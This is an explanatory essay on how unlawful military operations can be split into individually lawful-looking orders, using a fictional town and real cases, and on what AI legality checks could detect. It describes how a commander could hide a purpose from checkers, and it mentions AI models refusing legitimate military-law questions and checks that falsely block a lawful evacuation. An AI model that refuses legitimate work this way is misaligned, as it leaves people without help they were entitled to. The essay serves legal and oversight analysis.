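# Unlawful military operations split into lawful-looking orders, and what machine legality checks can detect

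## How orders, operations and machine legality checks fit together

A military operation is a set of orders that together serve one military purpose, such as holding a river crossing or evacuating a town. An order is a superior's instruction to do one task. The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern conduct in war, restricts single acts and also prohibits some things that exist only when several acts are combined. A commander can therefore break the law through a set of orders that would each be lawful if judged alone. Such a breach is an aggregate violation, and the people who carry out its parts may not know they are contributing to it.

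A legality check is a person's or machine's judgment about whether the recipient of an order may lawfully carry it out. In the US forces, this is largely work for judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers who advise commanders. Now that armed forces use AI systems for planning and targeting, some researchers and officers are asking whether software could do part of this work. How much a machine would catch depends on the quality of its legal judgment and on how much of the operation it is given to review.

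### From a commander's intent to a fragmentary order

In US practice, which most NATO armies roughly share, an operation starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. The staff, the officers responsible for intelligence, operations, logistics, civil affairs and so on, work out possible courses of action. The commander picks one, and the staff write it up as an operation order. The standard format has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), and specialists put the detail into annexes for engineers, transport, artillery and other specialties.

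Each lower headquarters then does the same. A brigade's order gives every battalion a task, the battalion staff turn that task into an order for their companies, and a company commander may brief the platoons by voice. Each order includes only what the next unit needs. During the operation, headquarters seldom reissue the full order. They send fragmentary orders, which contain only the changes, such as a different route, a new start time or an additional task. A reader needs the order being amended to fully understand a fragmentary order.

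US Army doctrine counteracts some of this narrowing by requiring an order to include the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, so that a subordinate who loses radio contact can still act sensibly. But the recipient gets only a few sentences of purpose, without the tasks of the neighbouring units, and so has little to check those sentences against. Secrecy rules also limit classified plans to people who need them for their work. The main reason recipients see so little of the plan, though, is lack of time. Nobody sends the engineers' annex to a transport platoon that has to put twenty buses outside a school by six in the morning, because the platoon has no use for it.

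### Three ways an operation gets split

Decomposition is the division of one task into smaller tasks, and it can happen for quite different reasons.

A commander who knows that an operation is unlawful, or who expects subordinates to refuse it, can word the orders so that no recipient can infer its purpose.

Routine staff work splits operations into much the same kinds of orders, with no bad intent. Logistics officers write the logistics orders and engineers write the engineering orders, and it can happen that nobody reads the full set to check whether the operation is lawful.

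The newest way to split an operation into orders is through an AI planner that hands subtasks to other systems. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes agents built on large language models. In these programs, the model plans a series of steps, uses other software or devices to carry them out, checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal. Her example is an agent directed to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It might generate sub-goals for surveillance coverage, threat identification and the coordination of interceptors, then reorder them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a human to rewrite the list. The sensors and drones that carry out the sub-goals receive taskings, and a tasking to an AI system is an order in the sense used above.

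Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far any armed force has got with this, but the plans are public. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). A few days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that turns a commander's plain language into tasks for autonomous vehicles.

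The three kinds of split can look identical on paper, but they differ in where someone could find the linkage (the knowledge that two orders belong to the same operation). When routine staff work splits an operation, the linkage is in the headquarters' files. When an AI planner does, it may log the linkage along with its sub-goals. A commander who splits an operation to hide its purpose has good reason to keep the linkage out of the files or to put a false purpose in them.

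### Language models in the 2026 Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Its forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. In one interface, a user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result.

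Maven later included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a dispute over permitted uses. According to CSIS, such models appear to let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, get help with possible courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could generate target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank the targets by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

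The language model's share of this is uncertain. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and priorities. Both rely on the Washington Post's reporting. The lower figure seems safer, since Claude may not have proposed every target that Maven helped to strike.

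Most of the legal argument about AI in this war has concerned single targets. On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part. A better check on that target might have caught the mistake, but a better check on any one target would not catch a violation that arises only when the orders are taken together.

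*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) includes a remark by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official. He said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. Feldstein was talking about strategy, but software that works target by target would leave a similar gap in law, because it would not address whether the operation as a whole is lawful.

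### Where a machine could judge legality

There are at least four points at which an AI system could run a legality check, and it would have less information at each successive point.

At the planning stage, a check could read a draft course of action or a complete operation order. It could compare the tasks within that document without any memory of other orders, but it would need such memory once the first fragmentary order went out. Maven already has a loosely related feature, described by CSIS, that uses a language model and a policy library to help staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. Those rules govern disclosure rather than the conduct of hostilities, but the feature is an example of a language model helping officials apply written rules inside a targeting platform.

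Target nomination is the stage at which a person or program proposes an object for attack. Judge advocates already advise on targeting decisions, often under great time pressure. Federal News Network has reported that the US Air Force is exploring whether AI could help them assemble that advice. The lawyers would keep their advisory role.

A check could also sit between an AI planner and the agents that receive its subtasks. Davidovic doubts that humans could do this checking in real time, given the volume and speed of the decisions. On this view, any workable oversight would have to use another AI tool, which would then be interpreting the rules itself. It is fair to worry about an AI tool exercising that judgment, but the volume and speed of the decisions are also why people might want an automated check here.

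The last place for a legality check is execution, where the machine that is to carry out the order would refuse. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard examine whether a robot should decline an order that appears manifestly unlawful. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that a weapon that can refuse orders is hard to reconcile with a declaration, signed by 54 countries, that military AI will stay within a responsible human chain of command. The machine carrying out the order would also normally have the least information about the rest of the operation.

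An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, proposes removing the lawyer at the command post from the path between sensor and weapon, because every radio transmission to that lawyer can expose the unit. It proposes training leaders to apply the law themselves instead.

One press claim suggests that a machine legality check has been fielded. The Decoder relays a statement by the Guardian that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike". If the claim is accurate, the check would operate at the target nomination stage. There is no public confirmation of it, and no description of what the software receives, which rules it applies or what follows from a negative answer. The six baseline capabilities that CSIS takes from Palantir's documentation include target management and generative AI but no legality check, although that list is not exhaustive.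 *Target Workbench*, Palantir's own account of a targeting tool, describes a log of changes and settings for the approvals that sensitive targets require. Those settings route a decision to a person without checking whether it is lawful.

A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The public record contains reported uses of language models for targeting and several proposals for legality checks, but no documented check in service. Classified systems may be different.

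It is unclear who would be responsible for such a check if it existed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes AI's compliance with the law, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. In October the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

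### Manifestly unlawful orders and the presumption of lawfulness

A machine legality check would need a standard, and the obvious candidate is the one that binds soldiers, which is whether an order is manifestly unlawful. An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would plainly see that it is illegal, without legal research. US military law uses nearly the same words to define when following orders stops being a defence. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful.

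*Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that US courts presume military orders are lawful and have rejected disobedience as a way to contest an order's lawfulness unless the order is clearly unlawful. In one case it cites, *United States v. New*, an Army medic named Michael New had refused in 1995 to put United Nations insignia on his uniform for a deployment to Macedonia. The order itself was innocuous, but New argued, among other things, that the deployment it served was unlawful. The courts upheld his conviction.

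Few orders are unlawful on their face. Lawfare gives an order to kill a vessel's shipwrecked crew as a clear example, but says most problematic orders are "in shades of gray", partly because so few cases have reached a court.

Language models do fairly well on the clear examples. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts that openly sought violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. The paper calls this ability fragile because the prompts had none of the indirection of real misuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military legal and ethical rules, found average accuracy between 81.1% and 95.4% across twenty mostly older or smaller models. The models rarely refused to answer, but when they did, it tended to be on questions that matter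 in the field, such as when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees.

Results are less reassuring on fuller scenarios. All the models tested in *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military decision scenarios, showed gaps in compliance with the law of armed conflict, and a model's readiness to refuse did little to predict how lawful its answers were when it did engage. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, though these were as violent as the others. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of legal judgment, even when the operation has not been split into parts.

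### Order-by-order checks and stateful checks

An order-by-order check takes only the current order *o* as input and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so its verdict is a function *f(o)*. A stateful check also uses *R*, a stored record of earlier orders that the system updates after each order, so its verdict is *g(o, R)*. The same language model could serve in either role, depending on what information the surrounding system stores and supplies.

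A useful stateful check needs a record in which related orders are linked, and it must use that record to assess legality. A log of ten thousand orders from forty headquarters helps little without those links. The agents that Davidovic describes remember past observations and decisions so that they can pursue their goals better, but a system could run for months on such a memory without ever using it to answer a legal question.

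### A fictional town

Suppose that a headquarters controls Ostrel, an invented town near a front line. Over ten days it issues six orders, each to a different unit:

1. Military police are to close the side roads around Ostrel to civilian traffic.
2. A civil affairs team is to register all residents by household and address.
3. A transport company is to requisition the local buses.
4. A public information team is to tell residents to leave by the northern road.
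5. A supply unit is to stop fuel deliveries to the pumping station that provides the town's water.
6. An engineer company is to demolish houses that earlier shelling damaged.

The commander wants the residents gone for good and has told only a few people so. None of the six orders mentions it.

A lawful twin is a lawful operation that contains nearly the same orders as an unlawful one. Ostrel's twin is a temporary evacuation, which the law of armed conflict permits in some circumstances while it prohibits forcible transfer. The commander expects heavy fighting and wants the residents out of the way until it ends. The headquarters issues the first five orders in exactly the same words. It does not issue the sixth, and it adds two others:

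7. A logistics battalion is to set up shelter for the residents, with food, water and medical care.
8. The civil affairs team is to bring the residents home once the fighting stops, using the register from order 2.

A check that blocks the buses is useful if the operation is a permanent removal, but in an evacuation the block is a false refusal that leaves people in a town about to come under fire. The transport company receives the same sentence in both cases. Timing makes them even harder to tell apart, because headquarters may not write order 8, the order for return, until the fighting is nearly over. On the day the buses leave, that order may be missing in both cases.

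## Violations that appear only when orders are read together

Many violations of the law of armed conflict, like the forcible transfer in Ostrel, are legally defined by several elements, and a single order shows only some of them. The missing element is usually a pattern of similar acts, a purpose, a legally required accompanying measure that nobody has ordered, or legal authority for the campaign as a whole. These categories are practical and have no legal standing, and a real case can fall under more than one.

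### Pattern: crimes against humanity

A single act, such as killing a prisoner, can be a war crime. Article 7 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) lists eleven kinds of act that can be crimes against humanity, including murder, imprisonment and deportation, but they qualify only if they are part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and the perpetrator knows of the attack.

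"Attack" here means a course of conduct in which people commit the listed acts many times, in line with the policy of a state or organisation. "Widespread" refers to scale and "systematic" to organisation, and a prosecutor has to show only one. In *Kunarac* (2001), a case about the detention and rape of Muslim women in the Bosnian town of Foča, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for patterns of crimes, meaning similar conduct repeated regularly and not by accident. International courts have commonly applied this test, according to Amnesty International's *Crimes against humanity in international law*. The Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, reproduces an International Criminal Court ruling that a prosecutor can use uncharged acts to prove that an attack took place.

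Most of the listed acts are crimes even when committed once, so a check can refuse an order to murder without information about the pattern. The pattern matters for acts that are sometimes lawful. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, lets an occupying power intern a civilian for imperative reasons of security. An order to detain one shopkeeper on that ground may be well founded. But if a headquarters issues 400 such orders in a week, covering every adult man of one minority, the security ground is hard to believe, even though each order reads like the first.

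Enforced disappearance can be split between two offices. The Rome Statute defines it as an arrest, detention or abduction with the state's involvement, followed by a refusal to acknowledge it or to say where the person is. The perpetrators must intend to keep the person outside the protection of the law for a prolonged period. A patrol might receive an order to arrest someone, and a week later a prison clerk might receive an order to refer all questions from families to a ministry that never answers them. Read separately, the two orders look like an ordinary arrest and a routine office instruction.

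The drafters of the court's rules expected this division of labour. *Article 7 Crimes against humanity* reproduces the court's Elements of Crimes, which do not require that the accused knew the precise details of the plan. The liability of a person who carries out one part is a separate matter.

To notice a pattern, a checker would need each order to state whom it affects, the individual ground for the measure, and the plan or policy behind it. The checker would then have to count across orders, because it can't detect the pattern from a single detention order, however it is worded, without knowing about the other 399.

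### Purpose: genocide, starvation, terror and collective punishment

Some prohibitions depend on why someone acts. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Besides killing, Article 6 of the Rome Statute covers measures that an administrative office could handle, such as transferring the group's children to another group or imposing living conditions meant to physically destroy the group.

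The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a handbook from Médecins Sans Frontières, explains that the rule on terror covers attacks and threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits collective punishment. A curfew after an ambush may be lawful if troops need it to search for the attackers, but it is unlawful if its purpose is to punish the whole town, and the order could have the same wording in both cases.

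Starvation is harder to judge because an army may lawfully besiege a town to defeat the enemy forces inside. It may also inspect relief convoys and set their routes and times. But it commits a war crime if it intentionally starves civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of objects indispensable to their survival, which includes wilfully impeding relief supplies. A brigade could do this through orders that each look like traffic control, such as one to search convoys at a checkpoint and another that makes their permits expire at noon.

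Lawyers disagree about how much the besieger's aim matters. The Pentagon's law of war manual allows forces to starve out enemy troops if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. On a stricter reading, a commander who continues a siege knowing that civilians will starve has adopted starvation as a method of warfare, whatever the original aim. A checker that applied the stricter reading could work largely from figures on food, water and the number of people in the besieged area. Under the manual's reading, it would also need evidence of the aim and some way to weigh the harm.

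In Ostrel, order 5 directs the supply unit to stop fuel deliveries to the pumping station. This deprives no resident of water if the last bus has already left, but anyone still in the town must either go without water or leave by the northern road. The order does not include the date on which the residents leave.

#### Inferring purpose from conduct

Few commanders write down an unlawful purpose, so courts infer it from what their forces did. The Yugoslavia tribunal did so in *Galić*, a case about the siege of Sarajevo. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around the city from September 1992 to August 1994. He argued that his troops were fighting an enemy army inside a city and that the civilian casualties were incidental. After reviewing a long series of sniping and shelling incidents, the trial judges found that his forces had attacked people at funerals, on trams, in markets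 and in their gardens, in many parts of the city and over many months. In 2003 a majority concluded that the primary purpose was to spread terror, and the appeals judges agreed in 2006. They held that a court can infer such a purpose from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the attacks; a single order gives little evidence of timing and none of duration.

*Galić* is of limited help with split operations because the individual acts in that case were already crimes. Deliberately shooting a civilian on a tram is unlawful whatever the wider purpose, and the pattern of such acts proved an additional crime. The inference from a pattern is weaker when every part has a plausible innocent explanation. The judges also had two years of incidents to work with, and the trial judgment came nine years after the last of them.

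The standard of proof for genocide is especially demanding. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if that intent is the only reasonable inference from the conduct. It dismissed both states' claims. Under that standard, a believable lawful explanation for the same orders defeats the inference. A checker that only had to decide whether to ask the headquarters a question could reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

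To detect a problem of purpose, a checker would need each order to state four things: the reason for the measure, the number of civilians it affects, what will replace anything it takes away, and when it ends. The reason is the least reliable, since a dishonest commander will give a false one. The other three are easier to compare with events. If the fuel order promises water tankers by Thursday and none arrive, the checker has evidence that the stated reason could not provide.

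### Omission: evacuation without shelter or return

Suppose that Ostrel is in occupied territory. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits forcible transfers of its residents "regardless of their motive". It then makes an exception. The occupying power may evacuate an area if the security of the population or imperative military reasons demand it, and the exception has conditions:

- The residents stay inside the occupied territory unless that is materially impossible.
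- The occupying power provides proper accommodation, as far as practicable, and moves people in satisfactory conditions of hygiene, health, safety and nutrition.
- It does not separate families.
- It brings people home as soon as hostilities in the area have ceased.

The Rome Statute has the same structure. It defines forcible transfer as coerced displacement "without grounds permitted under international law", so the crime depends partly on the absence of a lawful ground. In civil wars, the statute also makes it a war crime to order the displacement of civilians for reasons related to the conflict, unless their security or imperative military reasons require it.

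In Ostrel, the order to demolish damaged houses (order 6) is suspicious, but engineers do pull down houses that shelling has made dangerous. The orders for shelter and return (7 and 8), which only the lawful twin contains, carry out duties that Article 49 attaches to the power to evacuate. If nobody issues them or makes equivalent arrangements, the headquarters cannot credibly call the operation a temporary evacuation. The absence of these two orders is therefore the decisive evidence, but no unit in Ostrel would receive a document that mentions them.

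A checker could check for shelter arrangements on the evening before departure, because the shelter has to be ready when the first bus arrives. A missing order 8 suggests a violation only later, for example if the front moved on a month ago and the residents are still away.

The Yugoslavia tribunal faced a real version of this question in *Krstić* (2001), on the massacre at Srebrenica. In July 1995 General Radislav Krstić had ordered the procurement of buses, which carried women, children and elderly people out of the enclave. The trial judges found that this was not a lawful evacuation, because the town had already fallen, no military threat remained to justify the move, and the removal was a goal in itself. They had much more evidence than the bus orders, since soldiers had also terrorised the crowd and separated the men, whom they later killed. A quieter removal would leave less evidence,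 so the missing orders would matter more.

In *Stakić* (2006), about the expulsion of non-Serbs from the Prijedor area, the tribunal's appeals judges held that a humanitarian crisis does not justify displacement if the accused's own unlawful conduct caused it. At Ostrel, a headquarters that unlawfully cut off the water could not cite thirst as its reason to empty the town. The judges also held that deportation does not require an intent to keep people away permanently, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander wanted the residents gone for good. The missing return order still helps to show that the evacuation exception does not apply.

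A missing order is evidence only if the checker knows where it would have been. Another headquarters might be running the shelter, or a relief agency might have agreed to. One remedy would be to require every order that moves civilians to state the ground for the evacuation, the destination, the reference number of the shelter order, and the event that triggers the return, with the name of the officer responsible. The omission would then appear as a blank in the transport company's own order. A commander could still enter something false, but a person or a program can look up a reference number or an address.

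### Authority: the US strikes on alleged drug boats

An order can comply with every targeting rule and still belong to a campaign with no legal basis. The targeting rules apply to each attack separately. The target must be a military objective, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. These rules apply only in an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law allows lethal force only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to stop an imminent threat to life.

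The United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since 2 September 2025, saying they carry drugs for cartels. By 1 December 2026 it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

#### The two legal positions

The US government defends the strikes under both domestic and international law. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) bases the domestic argument on the president's constitutional authority as commander in chief and over foreign relations. The Defense Department has conceded that Congress did not authorise the use of force, as JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026) notes. Internationally, the government claims self-defence and says it is in a non-international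 armed conflict (one between a state and an armed group) with the cartels. If that is right, the law of armed conflict applies, and US forces may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The Justice Department's legal memo on the strikes is secret, but The Intercept (2025) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that it treats the drugs themselves as lawful targets because their sale funds the cartels.

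A single shipment of cocaine does not look like an attack on the United States, so the administration told Congress that its claim of an armed conflict relied on the cumulative effects of the cartels' hostile acts. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report for the American Society of International Law, argues that drug shipments would not amount to an armed attack even taken together, because an armed attack requires something like military force. It also doubts that the cartels are organised enough, or the violence intense enough, for an armed conflict to exist. It reports that international lawyers unconnected with the administration overwhelmingly reject the government's case. UN experts also rejected it in September 2026, taking the view that the crews are at most criminal suspects and that the law of armed conflict cannot justify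 killing them.

Even if an armed conflict did exist, the individual strikes might not be lawful. An analysis in Just Security, a journal of law and policy, finds no legal basis under the law of armed conflict for targeting the drugs, the boats or the people on board. A different Justice Department memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, treats civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" as taking direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* disputes that reading. The boat strikes are therefore a clear example of individually lawful strikes forming an unlawful campaign only if the government is right about who can be targeted but wrong that an armed conflict exists.

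On 2 September 2025, US forces struck the first boat again while two survivors were trying to climb back onto it, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. Some lawmakers have asked whether this was a war crime, a question that a check on a single order could have raised. The Defense Department insists that the survivors may still have been in the fight.

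#### What a checker could have done

A checker could find a defect of authority in a single strike order, because every strike order depends on the same premise, that an armed conflict exists. But it would need to know whether that premise is true before the first strike. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal court ruling, states that President Trump issued a directive on 25 July 2025 and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the order to execute it on 5 August. The first strike was on 2 September, and the Justice Department issued its legal memo three days later. A checker that asked for a written legal opinion on the day of the strike would not have found that memo, though officials may have given advice in other forms.

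For this class, an order would have to name the armed conflict or other legal basis it relies on, the opposing party, the document that authorises force, and the date of the legal opinion. A checker could then at least compare the government's statements with one another. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* recounts that the administration told Congress it was in an armed conflict, and also that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the statute that limits how long a president may use force without congressional approval. The two terms have different legal tests, so the statements do not strictly contradict each other, but a lawyer would want an explanation.

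The harder problem is deciding whose legal opinion the checker should follow. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling for executive branch employees in their official duties. Even with a complete memory of the campaign, a checker built for the Pentagon would probably have to accept their position that an armed conflict exists and approve one strike after another, while a checker with the same memory that followed most outside experts would refuse every strike.

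Human oversight of the strikes has had a similar limit. The Pentagon's watchdog said in May 2026 that it would examine whether the strikes followed the established targeting process, from the commander's intent to execution, but its review will not cover whether they were legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*.

#### Where the dispute stands

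The dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. Judge Engelmayer ruled in September that the president's privilege may protect the memo, and in October he refused to withdraw his demand for information about who has seen it. Both rulings concern secrecy, not whether the strikes are lawful. Survivors of one strike and relatives of two men killed in another have also sued the administration.

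The House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to committee. NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the vote as effectively killing them. Democrats have promised investigations when they take over the House in January. Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment* reports that Hegseth has defended the strikes, along with the operations in Iran, Venezuela and Yemen, by saying that "every one was a lawful operation ordered by the Commander-in-Chief". The dispute is about whether the president had the legal power to give the orders, since few people dispute who gave them.

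If he did not, the campaign may also belong in the "pattern" category. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, has called the strikes a systematic attack on civilians and therefore a crime against humanity, according to Truthout.

### The missing elements compared

| Violation | Element missing from a single order | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crime against humanity | Pattern: a widespread or systematic attack on civilians | Number of similar orders, who they affect, the stated grounds, signs of a common policy |
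| Enforced disappearance | Pattern: the link between a detention and the later refusal to acknowledge it | Detention records matched with replies to families and courts |
| Genocide | Purpose: intent to destroy a protected group | Repeated measures against the same group, their combined effect, statements by leaders, no other reasonable explanation |
| Starvation of civilians | Purpose: deprivation used as a method of warfare | Civilians still present, remaining food and water, delays to relief, any replacement supplies |
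| Terror against civilians | Purpose: spreading fear as the primary aim | Nature, manner, timing and duration of the attacks |
| Collective punishment | Purpose: penalising people for what others did | The event that came before the measure, who it affects, whether it meets a real security need |
| Forcible transfer | Omission: a valid ground, shelter and return | Ground for the evacuation, shelter order, return order once fighting ends, demolition of homes |
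| Campaign without a legal basis | Authority: an armed conflict or another lawful ground for using force | Authorising document, legal opinion and its date, the facts behind the claimed conflict |

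## Whether lawful attacks can add up to an unlawful campaign

Crimes such as forcible transfer depend on more than the amount of harm, for example on a pattern, a purpose or a missing order. An air campaign can raise the question of whether the total harm alone makes it unlawful. Suppose every strike hits a military target and kills a few civilians, and lawyers find each one acceptable, but after six months several thousand civilians are dead. The answer depends on whether lawyers apply the rule of proportionality to each strike, to a group of connected strikes, or to the whole campaign.

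### What counts as one attack

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks that an attacker should expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) reports general agreement that the rule is also part of customary law.

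A commander makes this comparison before the attack, using the information reasonably available at the time. The protocol does not define "excessive" or give a scale for comparing lives with military gains. The rule covers only attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Stopping fuel deliveries to Ostrel's pumping station is not an act of violence, so other rules, such as the one on starvation, would have to protect the residents.

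"Acts of violence" could mean one bomb or a month of bombing. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. The *Galić* trial judgment, in a paragraph the Case Matrix Network reproduces, cites both that description and a looser one, a course of conduct that involves acts of violence.

At least ten states, including the UK, Germany and France, declared when they ratified the protocol that the relevant advantage is the one they anticipate from "the attack considered as a whole and not only from isolated parts thereof". The United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, have made similar statements. Gillard turns this position into a test. The unit to assess is the single attack, unless its gain depends on other acts, in which case the unit is the operation that contains them.

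Gillard's examples show why states want the wider unit. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little while the neighbouring sites still work, so the unit is the whole set of attacks on those sites. In 1944 the Allies attacked targets around the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy, and the military advantage of those attacks can be judged only by counting the landing. But Gillard argues that whatever unit the attacker chooses must be the same for harm and for advantage. Each strike must still satisfy the other rules, including the requirement that its target be a military objective.

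The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The protocol contains neither "clearly" nor "overall". A defendant could point to gains elsewhere in the operation because the statute refers to "overall" advantage, but it has no matching word for harm elsewhere. Gillard warns against reading the crime's limits into the protocol's broader prohibition. A checker that took its rule from the Rome Statute would therefore approve some attacks that the protocol prohibits.

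### Repeated attacks in the grey area

In January 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that a series of attacks might be unlawful even if no single one clearly was. Paragraph 526 of its trial judgment in *Kupreškić* concerns attacks on military objectives that incidentally harm civilians and are legally doubtful, but do not plainly break the rules on precautions. The judges thought that if such attacks recur, and all or most fall "within the grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness", their cumulative effect might violate international law. They relied on the Martens clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule covers their situation.

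The passage has little authority as precedent. The case was about the massacre of Muslim villagers at Ahmići in 1993, so the judges could decide it without a theory of repeated strikes on military targets. They also held that the tribunal does not follow a doctrine of binding precedent. Their cumulative reasoning has a stronger basis when applied to persecution, a crime that usually consists of a series of acts. ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a summary of the judgment, reports their holding that a court must look at the cumulative effect of those acts because some may not be serious enough alone.

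Later that year, a committee advising the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called paragraph 526 progressive but its practical meaning ambiguous. The committee believed that several attacks that are all deemed lawful cannot amount to a crime merely because they are added together. It thought the judges meant an assessment of "the totality of civilian victims as against the goals of the military campaign".

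The judges and the committee were partly discussing different cases. The judges in *Kupreškić* addressed attacks of doubtful legality, while the committee addressed attacks already deemed lawful. A lawyer could accept the committee's reply and still worry more about forty doubtful strikes than about one.

The committee also considered NATO's totals. NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions, and about 500 civilians died, or roughly one for every 21 strike sorties. The committee concluded that these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. That conclusion seems fair, but the number of sorties does not measure military advantage. A campaign with as many sorties and civilian deaths would have the same ratio even if it achieved nothing.

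The total also doesn't show how unevenly the deaths were distributed. Human Rights Watch, whose count the committee used, documented 90 incidents with civilian deaths, and 12 of them accounted for nearly two-thirds of the dead. One of the worst incidents raises the question of what counts as one attack, even within a single flight. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge and hit a passenger train crossing it. The operator saw that the bridge was still standing and aimed a second bomb at its other end, but the train had slid forward, and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. If the two bombs were separate attacks, the second needed its own proportionality assessment that included the passengers. Even if they were one attack, the crew had a duty to suspend it once it became apparent that the harm would be excessive.

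The committee recommended against investigating the campaign or any incident in it, and the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this, as Amnesty International (2000) reported. The committee left open what to include when totalling harm and advantage, and what period or area the totals should cover.

Gillard agrees with the committee. She finds little, if any, support for the *Kupreškić* approach and thinks it counter-intuitive that a series of attacks could be disproportionate when none of them is. In her view, repeated high civilian harm may indicate that the attacker is not taking the precautions that Article 57 of the protocol requires. Repetition also affects what a commander should expect. If a staff predicts two deaths per strike but its strikes keep causing ten, it cannot reasonably keep predicting two. Its next strike may then be unlawful under the ordinary rule, without any need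 to add up the harm from the whole campaign.

### The case for a limit on overall harm

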